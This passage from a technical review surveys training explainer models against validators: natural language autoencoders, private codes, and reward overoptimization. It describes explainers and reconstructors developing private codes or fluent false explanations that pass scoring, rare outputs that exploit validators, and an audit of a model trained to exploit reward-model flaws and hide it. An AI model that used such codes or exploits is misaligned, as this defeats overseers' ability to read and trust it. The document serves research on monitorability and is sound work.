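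A more basic weakness is that the judges decide whether a response satisfies a rule, not whether the rule predicts the response, so a ban on something unrelated passes easily. In one example, a user asked for a company policy giving an AI assistant final control over which projects to prioritize, and the model wrote it. After training, its rule for requests about AI identity and control was not to explain how to hack credit card systems or describe suicide methods. All eight judges accepted the response, although their instructions told them to reject irrelevant rules. Pres and colleagues had tried asking the judges how likely a response was under the rule, but the answers varied too little to train on. They consider the loss of this predictive test their biggest limitation.

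Even so, the trained rules helped an outside model predict behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash read each rule and wrote new requests that, according to the rule, the model should refuse or answer. Before training, the model refused 36% of the requests it should have refused. After explanation training, it refused 92% and still answered 99% of those it should have answered. Some of this gain may come from rules that shifted to severe harms, which the model would refuse to help with anyway.

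A second test is less open to that objection, because Gemini wrote its 400 borderline requests without seeing the rules. It then predicted whether the model would refuse, with and without the rule. The simulatability gain is

(accuracy with the rule − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

This rose from −0.09 to 0.81, which corresponds to accuracy with the rule rising from about 71% to 95%, while accuracy without it stayed at 73%. The narrower rules were therefore informative, probably because the model is more permissive than its original rules claimed. However, a reader would still learn little about its position on AI authority from a rule about credit cards.

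### Training the behaviour instead

The same score can also train the responses. If y is the response and x′ is the question that asks for a rule, the policy gradient has two parts:

average of [∇log π(y|x) + ∇log π(z|x′)] · r

Explanation training keeps only the second part. Behaviour training keeps only the first, which changes the model's behaviour to match its stated rule. Pres and colleagues also tried weighting the two parts equally. For behaviour updates, they added a reward for engaging with requests, because a model that claims to refuse everything and does so is perfectly consistent.

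| Measure | Before | Explanations | Both | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused when the rule says to refuse | 36% | 92% | 91% | 62% |
| Simulatability gain | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.66 | −0.29 |
| Successful attacks on HarmBench | 15% | Small drop | 3.5% | 0.5% |

Behaviour training nearly eliminated successful attacks on HarmBench, which measures how often harmful requests get through, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%. After this training, Gemini predicted the model's behaviour correctly about 79% of the time without the model's rule, but only about 72% with it. The untrained rules were vague, so following them mostly made the model more cautious in general, which an outsider could predict without reading them. A team that wants informative explanations has to train the explanations themselves, even if training behaviour raises the same consistency score.

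### Explanations that teach a student

*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) rewards an explainer for helping a student model. The explainer sees a mathematics or programming problem with its solution and writes the steps between them. The student, a small model with fixed weights, acts as the validator and reads the problem and the explanation. The reward is mainly the average log-probability that the student gives to the correct solution, minus a penalty for steps that the student would find unlikely from the problem alone. The penalty is a KL divergence that compares the explainer, which knows the solution, with the student, which doesn't. Without this penalty, the explainer learned to copy the solution into the explanation.

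Cetin and colleagues then fine-tuned new students on the explanations and averaged their scores on three benchmarks. The average was 39.2 before this fine-tuning and 49.5 after training on the full method's explanations. Training on edited solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, gave 46.6, while training on explanations from the version without the penalty lowered the score to 34.1. Choosing the best of 16 explanations by the same reward, from the explainer before any reinforcement learning, gave 90% of the gain from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, or about two-thirds of the gain from the fully trained explainer.

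### Explanations that reveal a decision

In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) train an explainer to describe the reasoning behind an agent's decision, such as a move in the video game StarCraft II or an answer to an exam question. The explainer doesn't see the decision, so it can't repeat it. The validator, a flow-matching model, estimates how likely a reader would be to infer the decision from the explanation. Flow-matching models learn to turn random noise into samples from a distribution, here the judgements of three language models. Each sentence of the explanation gets its own reward, which is the change it makes to the validator's estimate for the true decision. Yang and colleagues train the explainer with PPO and retrain the validator once partway through, so the validator is fixed only within each round.

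GPT-4o inferred the decision from 76% of the StarCraft explanations and 80% of those for mathematics questions. Using the language models' judgements directly as rewards gave 64% and 69%. Rewarding only the whole explanation gave 75% and 77%, so most of the improvement came from the flow-matching model, not the sentence-level rewards. On mathematics questions, people inferred 89% of decisions correctly, against 59% with explanations from DPO, though each of the 45 participants saw only three samples. Masking any direct statement of the decision lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by at most 3.6 points. But an explainer that has to work out the decision itself can improve by solving more of the problems as well as by explaining better, and these accuracies don't separate the two.

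### Explanations of human choices

The behaviour to explain can also be human. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on choices between gambles, such as $27 for certain or a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. The model reasoned about what people would do, then predicted the share who would choose each option. The reward was 1 minus the absolute error in that share, plus a bonus for the right format. On new gambles, the mean squared error was 0.0148, about the same as the 0.0144 from supervised fine-tuning on the shares alone, which didn't produce any reasoning.

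Zhu and colleagues tested whether the trained model's reasoning carried any information by removing the final prediction and giving the rest to the untrained model. The untrained model's error fell from 0.069 to 0.021. The trained model did as badly as the untrained one had when it was given the untrained model's reasoning. Twenty volunteers, mostly researchers and graduate students, preferred the trained model's reasoning in 61.5% of comparisons, a modest but statistically significant majority.

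The reward alone did not make the text readable. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the human data with random numbers, the model predicted 50% every time and its reasoning often degenerated into multilingual gibberish. Standard GRPO also collapsed to predicting 50%, even on the real data. Several other reward functions didn't help, but removing the division by the group's standard deviation did. For L31/N8883, that change would make the advantages −0.21, 0.03, 0.61, −0.24 and −0.17. Their proportions would stay the same, but neurons whose candidates' scores differ widely would get more weight in training.

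### A validator built from human decisions

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) builds its validator from human decisions. Readers judged whether a person or an AI wrote a short text, using a list of features to look for that gave no verdict. The team collected 21,263 of these decisions and trained a simulator to predict the reader's choice from the text and the list. The simulator then stayed fixed while GRPO trained Qwen 3.6 27B to write better lists, with eight samples per text and penalties for KL divergence and length. If q is the predicted probability that a reader decides correctly, the reward is 1 + log q, with a floor of −5. A list that gives readers a 90% chance of being right gets a reward of 0.89, while one that gives them a 10% chance gets −1.30, so the penalty for misleading a reader is larger than the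 reward for helping one.

In a randomized experiment with new human decisions, readers were right 63.7% of the time with these lists. Accuracy was 8 to 12 points lower with lists from other training methods, including DPO on an AI judge's preferences and reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for its own correct verdicts. This is direct evidence that optimizing against a fixed simulator can help people as well as raise the simulator's score. It doesn't show that the lists are accurate, because the reward depends only on whether the reader reaches the right answer. If a list names only signs of AI writing when the text is by an AI, it implicitly tells the reader the answer and would earn a high reward even if the text contained none of those signs.

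## Training the explainer and the validator together

Shu and colleagues could train their simulator on thousands of human decisions before optimizing anything against it. Nobody can collect similar data for activation vectors, because nobody knows what a given vector means. Natural language autoencoders avoid the need for such data by training the validator alongside the explainer. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, and here the compressed form is English text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and published it in May 2026.

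### From activation to text and back

The method uses three copies of one language model. One copy, the target model, stays frozen. For each passage of text, the researchers record the activation vector h that the target model computes at one layer and one token. For the Claude models, they chose a layer two-thirds of the way through the network.

Another copy becomes the explainer. It is prompted to describe a vector, and the prompt contains a placeholder token. As in the work of Li and colleagues, a scaled version of h replaces that token's usual numerical representation. The explainer then writes z, four or five short snippets of text.

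The last copy becomes the reconstructor. It keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z inside a fixed prompt, and a learned linear map with an offset turns its activation at the final token into the estimate ĥ. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Take a batch of activations and sample a group of explanations for each one.
2. Update the reconstructor by one step of regression, with the explanations as inputs and the original activations as targets.
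3. Update the explainer by one step of reinforcement learning, with the reconstructor's accuracy as the reward.

Writing R(z) for the reconstructor's output, the two objectives are

reconstructor: minimize the average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

explainer: maximize the average of −log‖h − R(z)‖ − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where π₀ is the explainer as it was when reinforcement learning began. The two updates run in parallel on the same batch. For the explainer's update, the reconstructor counts as a fixed scorer, so a single step looks just like policy-gradient training against a fixed validator (for open models, the team used GRPO). But by the next step the reconstructor has changed, and it has become better at reading this particular explainer's text.

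### How words can lose their meaning

Suppose the explainer starts writing "market" for passages set in a forest and "forest" for passages set in a market. A frozen reconstructor that had learned the ordinary meanings would rebuild the wrong vectors, and the score would fall. But if the reconstructor is still training, it can learn the swapped meanings, and the score then recovers completely.

This follows from the loss. For a given explainer, the best possible reconstructor returns the average of all the activations that lead to the text z, which is E[h|z]. The loss that remains is

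E‖h − E[h|z]‖²

or the variance among activations that share an explanation. It depends on how the explainer groups activations and not on which words it attaches to each group. With a flexible enough reconstructor, any consistent relabelling of the texts leaves the loss unchanged.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, compares joint training to the signalling games of the philosopher David Lewis. In these games, a speaker sees something and sends a signal, a listener acts on it, and both get a reward if the action fits what the speaker saw. The signal means whatever the pair has settled on. An explainer and a reconstructor that train only with each other can settle on a private code in the same way. The code can be gibberish, but it can also be fluent English with the wrong details.

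A real reconstructor starts as a language model already trained on English, so ordinary meanings are the easiest for it to learn. The method depends heavily on this starting point.

### Starting from readable text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first started both models as plain copies of the target. The explainer had never received an activation in place of a word, so it wrote nonsense, and training was unstable. Some runs ended in garbled text even though FVE rose, so the reconstructor was getting information from text that people couldn't read.

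They therefore added a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read passages cut off at random points and wrote summaries listing the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The explainer learned to write these summaries from h, and the reconstructor learned to rebuild h from them. The warm start alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the style of the summaries persisted through the rest of training.

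Claude never sees the activation, so its summaries are guesses based on the passage. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests how much the content of these summaries matters, using Qwen2.5-7B. In one run, Claude had to write summaries that were related to the passage but false. After the warm start, FVE was 0.33 with false summaries and 0.61 with normal ones. After reinforcement learning, it was 0.68 and 0.70, although more than 99% of the claims from the explainer trained on false summaries were still implausible.

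Reconstruction training therefore did almost nothing to correct a bad start. The false summaries usually quoted the last words of the passage correctly, which may account for most of the score. An explainer whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each normal summary, the one about the last token, reached 0.67. Alternatively, the false statements may have varied with the passage in a regular way, and the reconstructor may have learned the pattern, in effect a code. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

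### The KL penalty, the token limit and the logarithm

The KL penalty, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit with keeping the explanations fluent, works much better against gibberish than against a code made of ordinary words. Suppose the warm-started explainer would write "forest" for some activation with probability 0.3 and "market" with probability 0.1. Always writing "market" there adds 2.3 to the KL divergence, while always writing "forest" adds 1.2. A garbled token with a probability of one in a million adds 13.8, and garbled text contains many such tokens. The penalty for a fluent but false explanation can therefore be only slightly larger than the penalty for a true one.

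The token limit restricts copying. An explainer could score well by reproducing the passage that the activation came from, which would be readable but tell researchers nothing new. The Claude explainers write fewer than 500 tokens and were trained on activations from longer contexts, so they can't copy the whole context, though they sometimes quote whole sentences.

Training under a tight length limit also removes useless text. In another run of *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, every warm-start summary ended with a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage. The explainer learned to add this sentence every time, but stopped completely within the first 100 of about 780 iterations of reinforcement learning. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that never changes carries no information about the activation.

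But a short limit doesn't stop the explainer from copying the most useful part of a passage. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave the explainer the activations at 12 consecutive tokens instead of one. Its explanations then repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the passage on average, compared with 2.8 for the normal version. A reconstructor that read only the last 12 tokens of the passage, with no explanation, reached an FVE of 0.64, not far below this explainer's score of about 0.8. The explainer did about as well as the normal version on most of their other tests, so the copying hadn't yet displaced much useful content.

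Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added the logarithm to the reward because a few activations in Gemma-3-27B are far longer than the rest and produced enormous errors. They now scale every activation to length 1, so that reason no longer applies, but the logarithm still changes how much credit each explanation gets. If three explanations of one activation have errors of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, their GRPO advantages are 1.07, 0.27 and −1.34 without the logarithm and 1.22, 0 and −1.22 with it. In informal experiments, removing the logarithm slowed training but gave better-written explanations at the same FVE, so the team suggests it may be better to leave it out.

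### What improved during training

The explainers for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised the FVE by about the same amount.

FVE can rise because the explanations contain more information or because the reconstructor has become better at reading them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also ran five tests in which they could anticipate what an activation should contain, such as a user's gender or occupation when the conversation implies it. A grader tried to recover this information from the explanations. Training improved results on all five tests for all three models, though sometimes only slightly. The explainer for Opus 4.6, for example, rose from 83% to 86% on a classification test. This explainer had the lowest FVE of the three but did best on four of the five tests, so FVE is a poor way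 to compare explainers for different models.

A language model that read the original passage would probably do well on these tests too, so the tests track progress during training but don't show that the explanations are worth having. Bazzani and Mossing looked for questions that Qwen3-8B answers badly from the text, such as when an author wrote a book or what an essay writer's native language is. Under almost every wording of the questions, Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from explanations of its own activations than from the text. This advantage depends on which model reads the text. Claude Opus 4.8 answered much more accurately from the text alone.

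Bazzani and Mossing also followed their tests through 500 iterations of GRPO, each with 256 activations and eight explanations per activation. Every test improved sharply in the first 100 iterations. After that the results diverged:

| Test of the explanations | After iteration 100 |
|---|---|
| Reveal a secret word that the model was trained to hide | Kept improving for most of training |
| Reveal a concept that researchers added to the activations | Kept improving for most of training |
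| Show whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | Little change |
| Indicate the age of a blog's author | Little change |
| Indicate when an author wrote a book | Got worse |
| Name a plausible method behind a mathematical answer | Got worse |

The reconstruction reward was still rising when the last two tests got worse, so a team that used FVE alone to decide when to stop training would miss the decline. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that, as training goes on, the details most useful to the reconstructor replace those useful to a human investigator.

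### Using the explanations in audits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models and to hide this. An AI agent had to find the motive behind the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, agents with the explanations succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the model's training data. Agents without the explanations succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

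Most attempts still failed, and the choice of layer mattered. Explainers trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the reward models behind them. The explainer also started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already held some knowledge of the hidden motive, and some of what it wrote could have come from them instead of the activation. An auditor looking for the motive may not care, but this possibility matters for the claim that the explanations describe activations.

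An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. When the team audited it, explanations of the model kept mentioning Russian well before the answer began. This led the team to guess that some training examples paired translated questions with untranslated answers, and they then found such examples in the training data.

The team also fine-tuned explainers from four stages of training to answer specific questions about activations. All of them did better than a copy of Opus 4.6 that had only the question-answering training. But further reinforcement learning didn't reliably help, and the version fine-tuned from the warm start alone sometimes beat those from later stages. Much of the general skill of reading activations may therefore come from the warm start.

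### Chalnev's Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles

Slava Chalnev independently built a very similar system in 2026, called Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles, which explains activations from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B. Chalnev warm-started the explainer on about 50,000 examples of answering questions about activations or predicting the surrounding text, rather than writing summaries. Chalnev then ran 4,000 steps of GRPO with four candidate explanations per activation, using the cosine similarity between h and ĥ as the reward. If both vectors have length 1, their squared distance is 2 minus twice this similarity, so rewarding a smaller squared distance would rank explanations in the same order. The KL penalty pulled the explainer towards the original Qwen model rather than the warm-started version.

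When Chalnev rebuilt vectors from the explanations of 1,000 activations, the closest original activation was the right one 95.7% of the time. But details in the explanations were often wrong. For example, a word problem about Alice giving away apples was described as Sarah giving away marbles. Šekrst and Geld's central criticism of the whole approach, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), is that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation without describing it correctly.

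Chalnev also compared the explanations with linear probes, which are simple classifiers each trained to answer one question directly from the activation. GPT-5 answered the same questions by reading the explanations.

| Question about the text | Linear probe | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Is it positive or negative? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Is it about sports? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Is it in the past tense? | 97.5% | 94.5% |
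| Which of two languages is it in? | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The language result was no better than guessing because the explainer had trained only on English. Adding other languages to the training data raised it to 78.5%. On multiplication problems with two-digit answers, the explanations never gave the exact answer, but a probe found the first digit every time, so the activation contained information that the explainer failed to put into words.

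Chalnev concluded that the reward encourages the explainer to guess the passage, partly because the reconstructor is itself a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Text that resembles the original passage puts this copy into a similar state. The explainer can also draw its own conclusions from the guessed passage, and a reader can't tell whether a statement came from the activation or from the explainer's reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge both problems in their own system.

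### Searching for private codes

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested for private codes in a setting where the true content of every activation is known. Dingeto trained small target models on short stories built from templates, with slots for details such as a name, a place and an object. Dingeto read each activation after some details had appeared but before others, so it could not contain the later ones, and then trained an explainer and a reconstructor together on these activations.

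One story was about Mia in a forest with a compass. The explanation put Mia at a market with a mirror, and it still scored 0.94 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Replacing the false "market" with another place lowered the score by 0.10, and replacing the false "mirror" lowered it by 0.11. Replacing the true "Mia" lowered it by only 0.01, so the reconstructor relied far more on the false words than on the true one.

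Such codes appeared in all five runs. To check that they were private, Dingeto scored the same explanations with a second reconstructor that had never trained on this explainer's output. In the slots with codes, the share of words that affected the score fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True details that had affected the score still did, so the second reconstructor wasn't simply worse at reading explanations.

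The explainer in these runs learned through a form of expert iteration, not policy gradients. Private codes are therefore a risk of joint training, whichever method updates the explainer. In five further runs, Dingeto also trained the target model to keep chosen details easy to read from its activations, and no codes appeared. This suggests that codes develop when the explainer can't find the true details but can still lower the error by using other words consistently.

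The evidence from larger models is more reassuring but less direct. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing explanations or translating them into French barely lowered FVE, and Denamganaï got a similar result on a released explainer. These tests rule out codes that depend on exact wording or word order. They would not detect a code like Dingeto's, because a faithful paraphrase of "Mia at the market carrying a mirror" still contains the market and the mirror.

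An experiment with a rhyme gives better evidence that words keep their normal meanings. Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the explanation of its activation included this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the explanation to be about a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme as intended, usually to "mouse" or "house". This would be unlikely if the reconstructor had a private meaning for "mouse". Šekrst and Geld draw a weaker conclusion from a similar experiment, in which the edit changed "reward" to "penalty". They suggest that adding the vector may have worked like adding an instruction to the prompt, which would change the model's answer whether or not the original explanation correctly described a belief.

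*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports that, for Qwen 3.6-27B, about 90% of the specific names, numbers and quotations in the explanations had no support in the passage. Yet replacing them with others of the same kind lowered FVE by 0.219, while rewriting the topics and style lowered it by only 0.072. These false details could be a private code or near misses. "Sarah" is wrong for Alice, but it still conveys that the passage mentions a woman. An independent reconstructor could distinguish the two cases, because it could use a near miss but not a private code. Another 800 training steps with a reward for names and numbers that do occur in the passage raised their share from 12% to 42% without lowering FVE, so the false details were not necessary for that level of reconstruction.

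### Freezing the reconstructor or reranking with it

If researchers froze the reconstructor after the warm start, they would again be training the explainer against a fixed validator. Swapping "market" and "forest" would permanently lower the score, because the reconstructor could never learn the new meanings. The explainer could still exploit the reconstructor's existing mistakes, but the two could not develop new conventions together.

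Freezing the reconstructor would probably lower FVE. A warm-started reconstructor has been trained only on Claude's summaries, so it may reconstruct poorly from explanations that are more specific or differently organized, even when they are better. Joint training lets it learn to use them. The published rise in FVE from 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8 is therefore hard to interpret, because it may partly depend on the reconstructor's adaptation. Training the same explainer against a frozen reconstructor and against a jointly trained one would show how much, but no one seems to have published that comparison. Training a new reconstructor on the finished explainer's output would not answer the question, because the new reconstructor would also learn any private code. Dingeto's independent reconstructor was informative because it had never been trained on that output.

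A compromise would be to keep training the reconstructor but regularly score the explanations with an independent one. In Dingeto's runs with codes, explanations scored 0.17 to 0.38 higher with their own reconstructor than with the independent one. In the runs without codes, the difference was about 0.003. A growing difference during training would be a warning that the explainer and reconstructor were developing a code.

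If both models come straight from the warm start, best-of-n reranking avoids joint adaptation because neither model changes in response to the other. But it can select only from what the warm-started explainer already writes, and those samples have an average FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reranking a jointly trained explainer's output with its own reconstructor would raise FVE further but would not protect against the code the two models share, because that reconstructor would give the highest scores to the explanations that use the code most consistently.

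Reranking for truthfulness helps only a little. Dingeto took five explanations per activation from a released explainer for Qwen-2.5-7B and had a language model choose the most truthful one, which reduced the share of false claims from 75% to 69%. Reranking with a reconstructor, which doesn't select for truth, would probably reduce it less.

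## Why a higher score can mean a worse explanation

An explanation can score highly because it is good or because the validator gives it too high a score. Selecting for high scores favours both kinds, so whether selecting more strongly helps depends on which kind is more common among the highest-scoring explanations.

### Quality plus validator error

Write the score as

r(x,z) = q(x,z) + e(x,z)

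where q is the explanation's quality, measured on the same scale as the score, and e is the validator's error. Unlike the luck in a small set of test excerpts, this error would remain with unlimited test text. A simulator might, for example, overrate every description that lists words.

Suppose that q and e are independent across the explainer's samples for one input, and that both follow normal distributions, with standard deviations σ_q and σ_e. Each extra point of score then brings σ_q²/(σ_q² + σ_e²) points of quality on average. Best-of-n raises the expected score by m(n) · √(σ_q² + σ_e²), where m(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, so it raises expected quality by

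m(n) · σ_q² / √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

As a validator's error grows, best-of-n selection raises the score more but improves quality less. With n = 25 and a perfect validator, score and quality both rise by 1.97σ_q. If the error has the same variance as quality, the score rises by 2.78σ_q and quality by 1.39σ_q. If the error's standard deviation is twice that of quality, the score rises by 4.39σ_q and quality by only 0.88σ_q.

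Still, quality never falls in this model, however large n becomes. It can fall only if the errors are related to quality or follow a different distribution.

### When the top scores are mostly errors

The validator's errors can be negatively correlated with quality. If the correlation is ρ and both are still normal, quality falls as the score rises whenever ρ is below −σ_q/σ_e. This can happen only if the errors vary more than quality does and the validator tends to overrate worse explanations.

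The relation can also change near the top of the range. Suppose an explanation's quality equals its score percentile for the lower 95% of the explainer's output, while the top 5% consists of worthless text that fools the validator. On a random sample of explanations, the correlation between percentile and quality would be 0.73, which looks reassuring. The expected quality of the best-of-n winner is n/(n + 1) · 0.95^(n+1):

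| n | Average score percentile of the winner | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| 25 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

The top-scoring explanation is best at n = 4, and by n = 25 it is worse than a single random sample. A team that checked its validator only on ordinary explanations would not expect this.

A very high score is also weaker evidence of quality when the validator's errors are heavy-tailed. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of one exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential in t, so extreme errors are uncommon but not negligible. A very high score then most likely comes from one huge error on an explanation of ordinary quality, whereas with normal errors it usually reflects both high quality and a favourable error.

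Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a precise version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If quality and error are independent and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of everything that scores above a threshold returns to the overall average as the threshold rises, so selecting with a high enough threshold gives almost no improvement. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, average quality instead grows without limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

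A simulation score can't exceed 1, so its errors can't be arbitrarily large, but they can still fill the top of the range, as the table shows.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models for chat answers. On 16,000 texts written by a chat model, the larger reward model's scores looked roughly normal. An automated search for strings that this reward model overrates found only modestly higher scores, on text that the chat model would almost never write. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. The reassuring theorems also require errors to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are in practice.

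### A one-in-a-million exploit

Suppose the explainer writes a certain worthless text with probability one in a million, and the validator always gives that text the top score. Best-of-25 returns it whenever it is among the 25 samples, which happens in about 1 case in 40,000.

Expert iteration compounds this. After t rounds of perfect distillation, one sample from the explainer is as good as the best of n^t from the original, so the exploit's probability is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^(25^t) with n = 25:

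| Rounds of expert iteration | How often a single sample is the exploit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 40,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 3 | 1 in 65 |
| 4 | 32% |
| 5 | More than 99.9% |

A team that inspected a few dozen explanations after each round would probably see nothing wrong until the fourth.

The calculation assumes that the exploit beats every other text for the input in question and that distillation is exact, though real fine-tuning falls well short of that. It also assumes that the exploit keeps its expected share of the winners, which a finite run can't guarantee. In a round the size of the one Choi and colleagues ran, with 50 samples for each of about 4,000 cases, a one-in-a-million text has an 18% chance of appearing at all. If it doesn't appear, the validator can't reward it and fine-tuning has no example of it to copy. If it appears once, it makes up 1 in 4,000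 of the training targets, five times its expected share.

Policy-gradient training has the same limitation when an exploit raises the score only in its complete form. But many exploits may raise the score even when incomplete. Suppose an exploit combines three independent features, each of which appears in 1% of explanations and raises the score a little on its own. All three occur together once in a million samples, but a group of 64 samples will contain about two explanations with at least one of them. Training makes these features more common. Once each appears in half of all explanations, one sample in eight contains the full exploit, and the validator can reward it directly.

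Expert iteration can do the same, since each round samples from the updated explainer. Best-of-n can't, because it always samples from the original explainer, so for a fixed n it makes any text at most n times as likely as before.

### What KL divergence leaves out

Researchers often use KL divergence to measure how hard a method has optimized. Best-of-n multiplies an explanation's probability by n · F(r)^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winners gives

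KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is 0.81 for n = 5, 2.26 for n = 25 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. According to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, the formula is an upper bound, although earlier papers treated it as exact. The true value is lower when the explainer repeats itself. If it writes only two texts, equally often, the KL divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, whatever n is.

Two explainers with the same KL divergence from the original can carry very different risks. An explainer that writes the one-in-a-million exploit 20% of the time and otherwise behaves exactly like the original has a KL divergence of 0.2 · log(200,000) + 0.8 · log 0.8, or 2.26. Best-of-25 has the same divergence, but this explainer produces the exploit 8,000 times as often. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the change in probability, so an enormous change to one rare text adds about as much to the total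 as moderate changes to many common ones.

An explainer can also move far from the original without its scores changing, for instance by starting every explanation with the same new phrase. For such reasons, Gao, Schulman and Hilton concluded in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that KL divergence is unsuitable for comparing how much different methods optimize. In their experiments, reinforcement learning reached a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain.

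### The curves from 2022

Gao and colleagues produced the standard measurements of overoptimization, using reward models for chat answers. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, as a stand-in for true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences. When they optimized a chat model against one of these smaller models, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

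With d = √KL, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and on the reward model. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, quality under best-of-n would peak at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 and takes about 147 samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

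They attribute the linear term mainly to errors like those in the normal model, which waste some of the optimization. They attribute the β term, which eventually makes quality fall, mainly to outputs unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Larger reward models and more training data reduced overoptimization. Larger chat models gained less from optimization but overoptimized by about the same amount.

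The two methods looked very different when compared at the same KL divergence, but much more alike at the same optimized score. Reinforcement learning initially had the larger gap between optimized and gold scores, but it reached a higher peak gold score.

These experiments used GPT-3 models, so the constants don't apply to current explainers. Newer work has found the same rise and fall, including in training without an explicit reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences. A length penalty did not fix the problem. Using offline DPO therefore does not automatically protect RewardExplainer from overoptimization.

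### How many samples are too many

Theory from 2025 and 2026 explains why best-of-n needs a limit, although its authors, too, had chat answers and mathematics problems in mind. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, studied regret, the amount by which the quality of the chosen output falls short of a better policy's. For scores between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that the regret of best-of-n is at most about

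C/n + ε · √n

Here ε is the validator's root-mean-square error on the original model's outputs. C measures how rarely the original model writes what the better policy would write. If the better policy always gives the same explanation, and the original model writes it with probability p, then C is 1/p.

Drawing more samples makes it more likely that the candidates include a good explanation, which shrinks C/n. It also makes a serious validator error more likely, which increases ε · √n. The best n is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), so halving the validator's error raises the best n by about 60%.

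Huang, Block and colleagues also constructed cases in which regret does grow like ε · √n, using rare outputs that the validator overrates. The one-in-a-million exploit is such an output. Even if the validator overrates it by a full point and is otherwise perfect, ε is only 0.001. Average accuracy on ordinary explanations provides almost no information about such an error.

In practice a team can look for the turning point directly. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that, under fairly general conditions, the expected quality of best-of-n either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once. Their method, HedgeTune, needs a sample of outputs with both a score and a trusted measure of quality. It converts scores to percentiles u, estimates quality q(u) at each percentile, and solves

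∫ q(u) · (1 + n · log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0

with u running from 0 to 1. This is the condition for the average quality of the winner to stop changing with n. In the example with a worthless top 5%, it would find the peak near n = 4. For explanations, the trusted measure could be human ratings, with extra ratings near the top of the range, where the estimate matters most. A few hundred ratings would still miss a one-in-a-million exploit.

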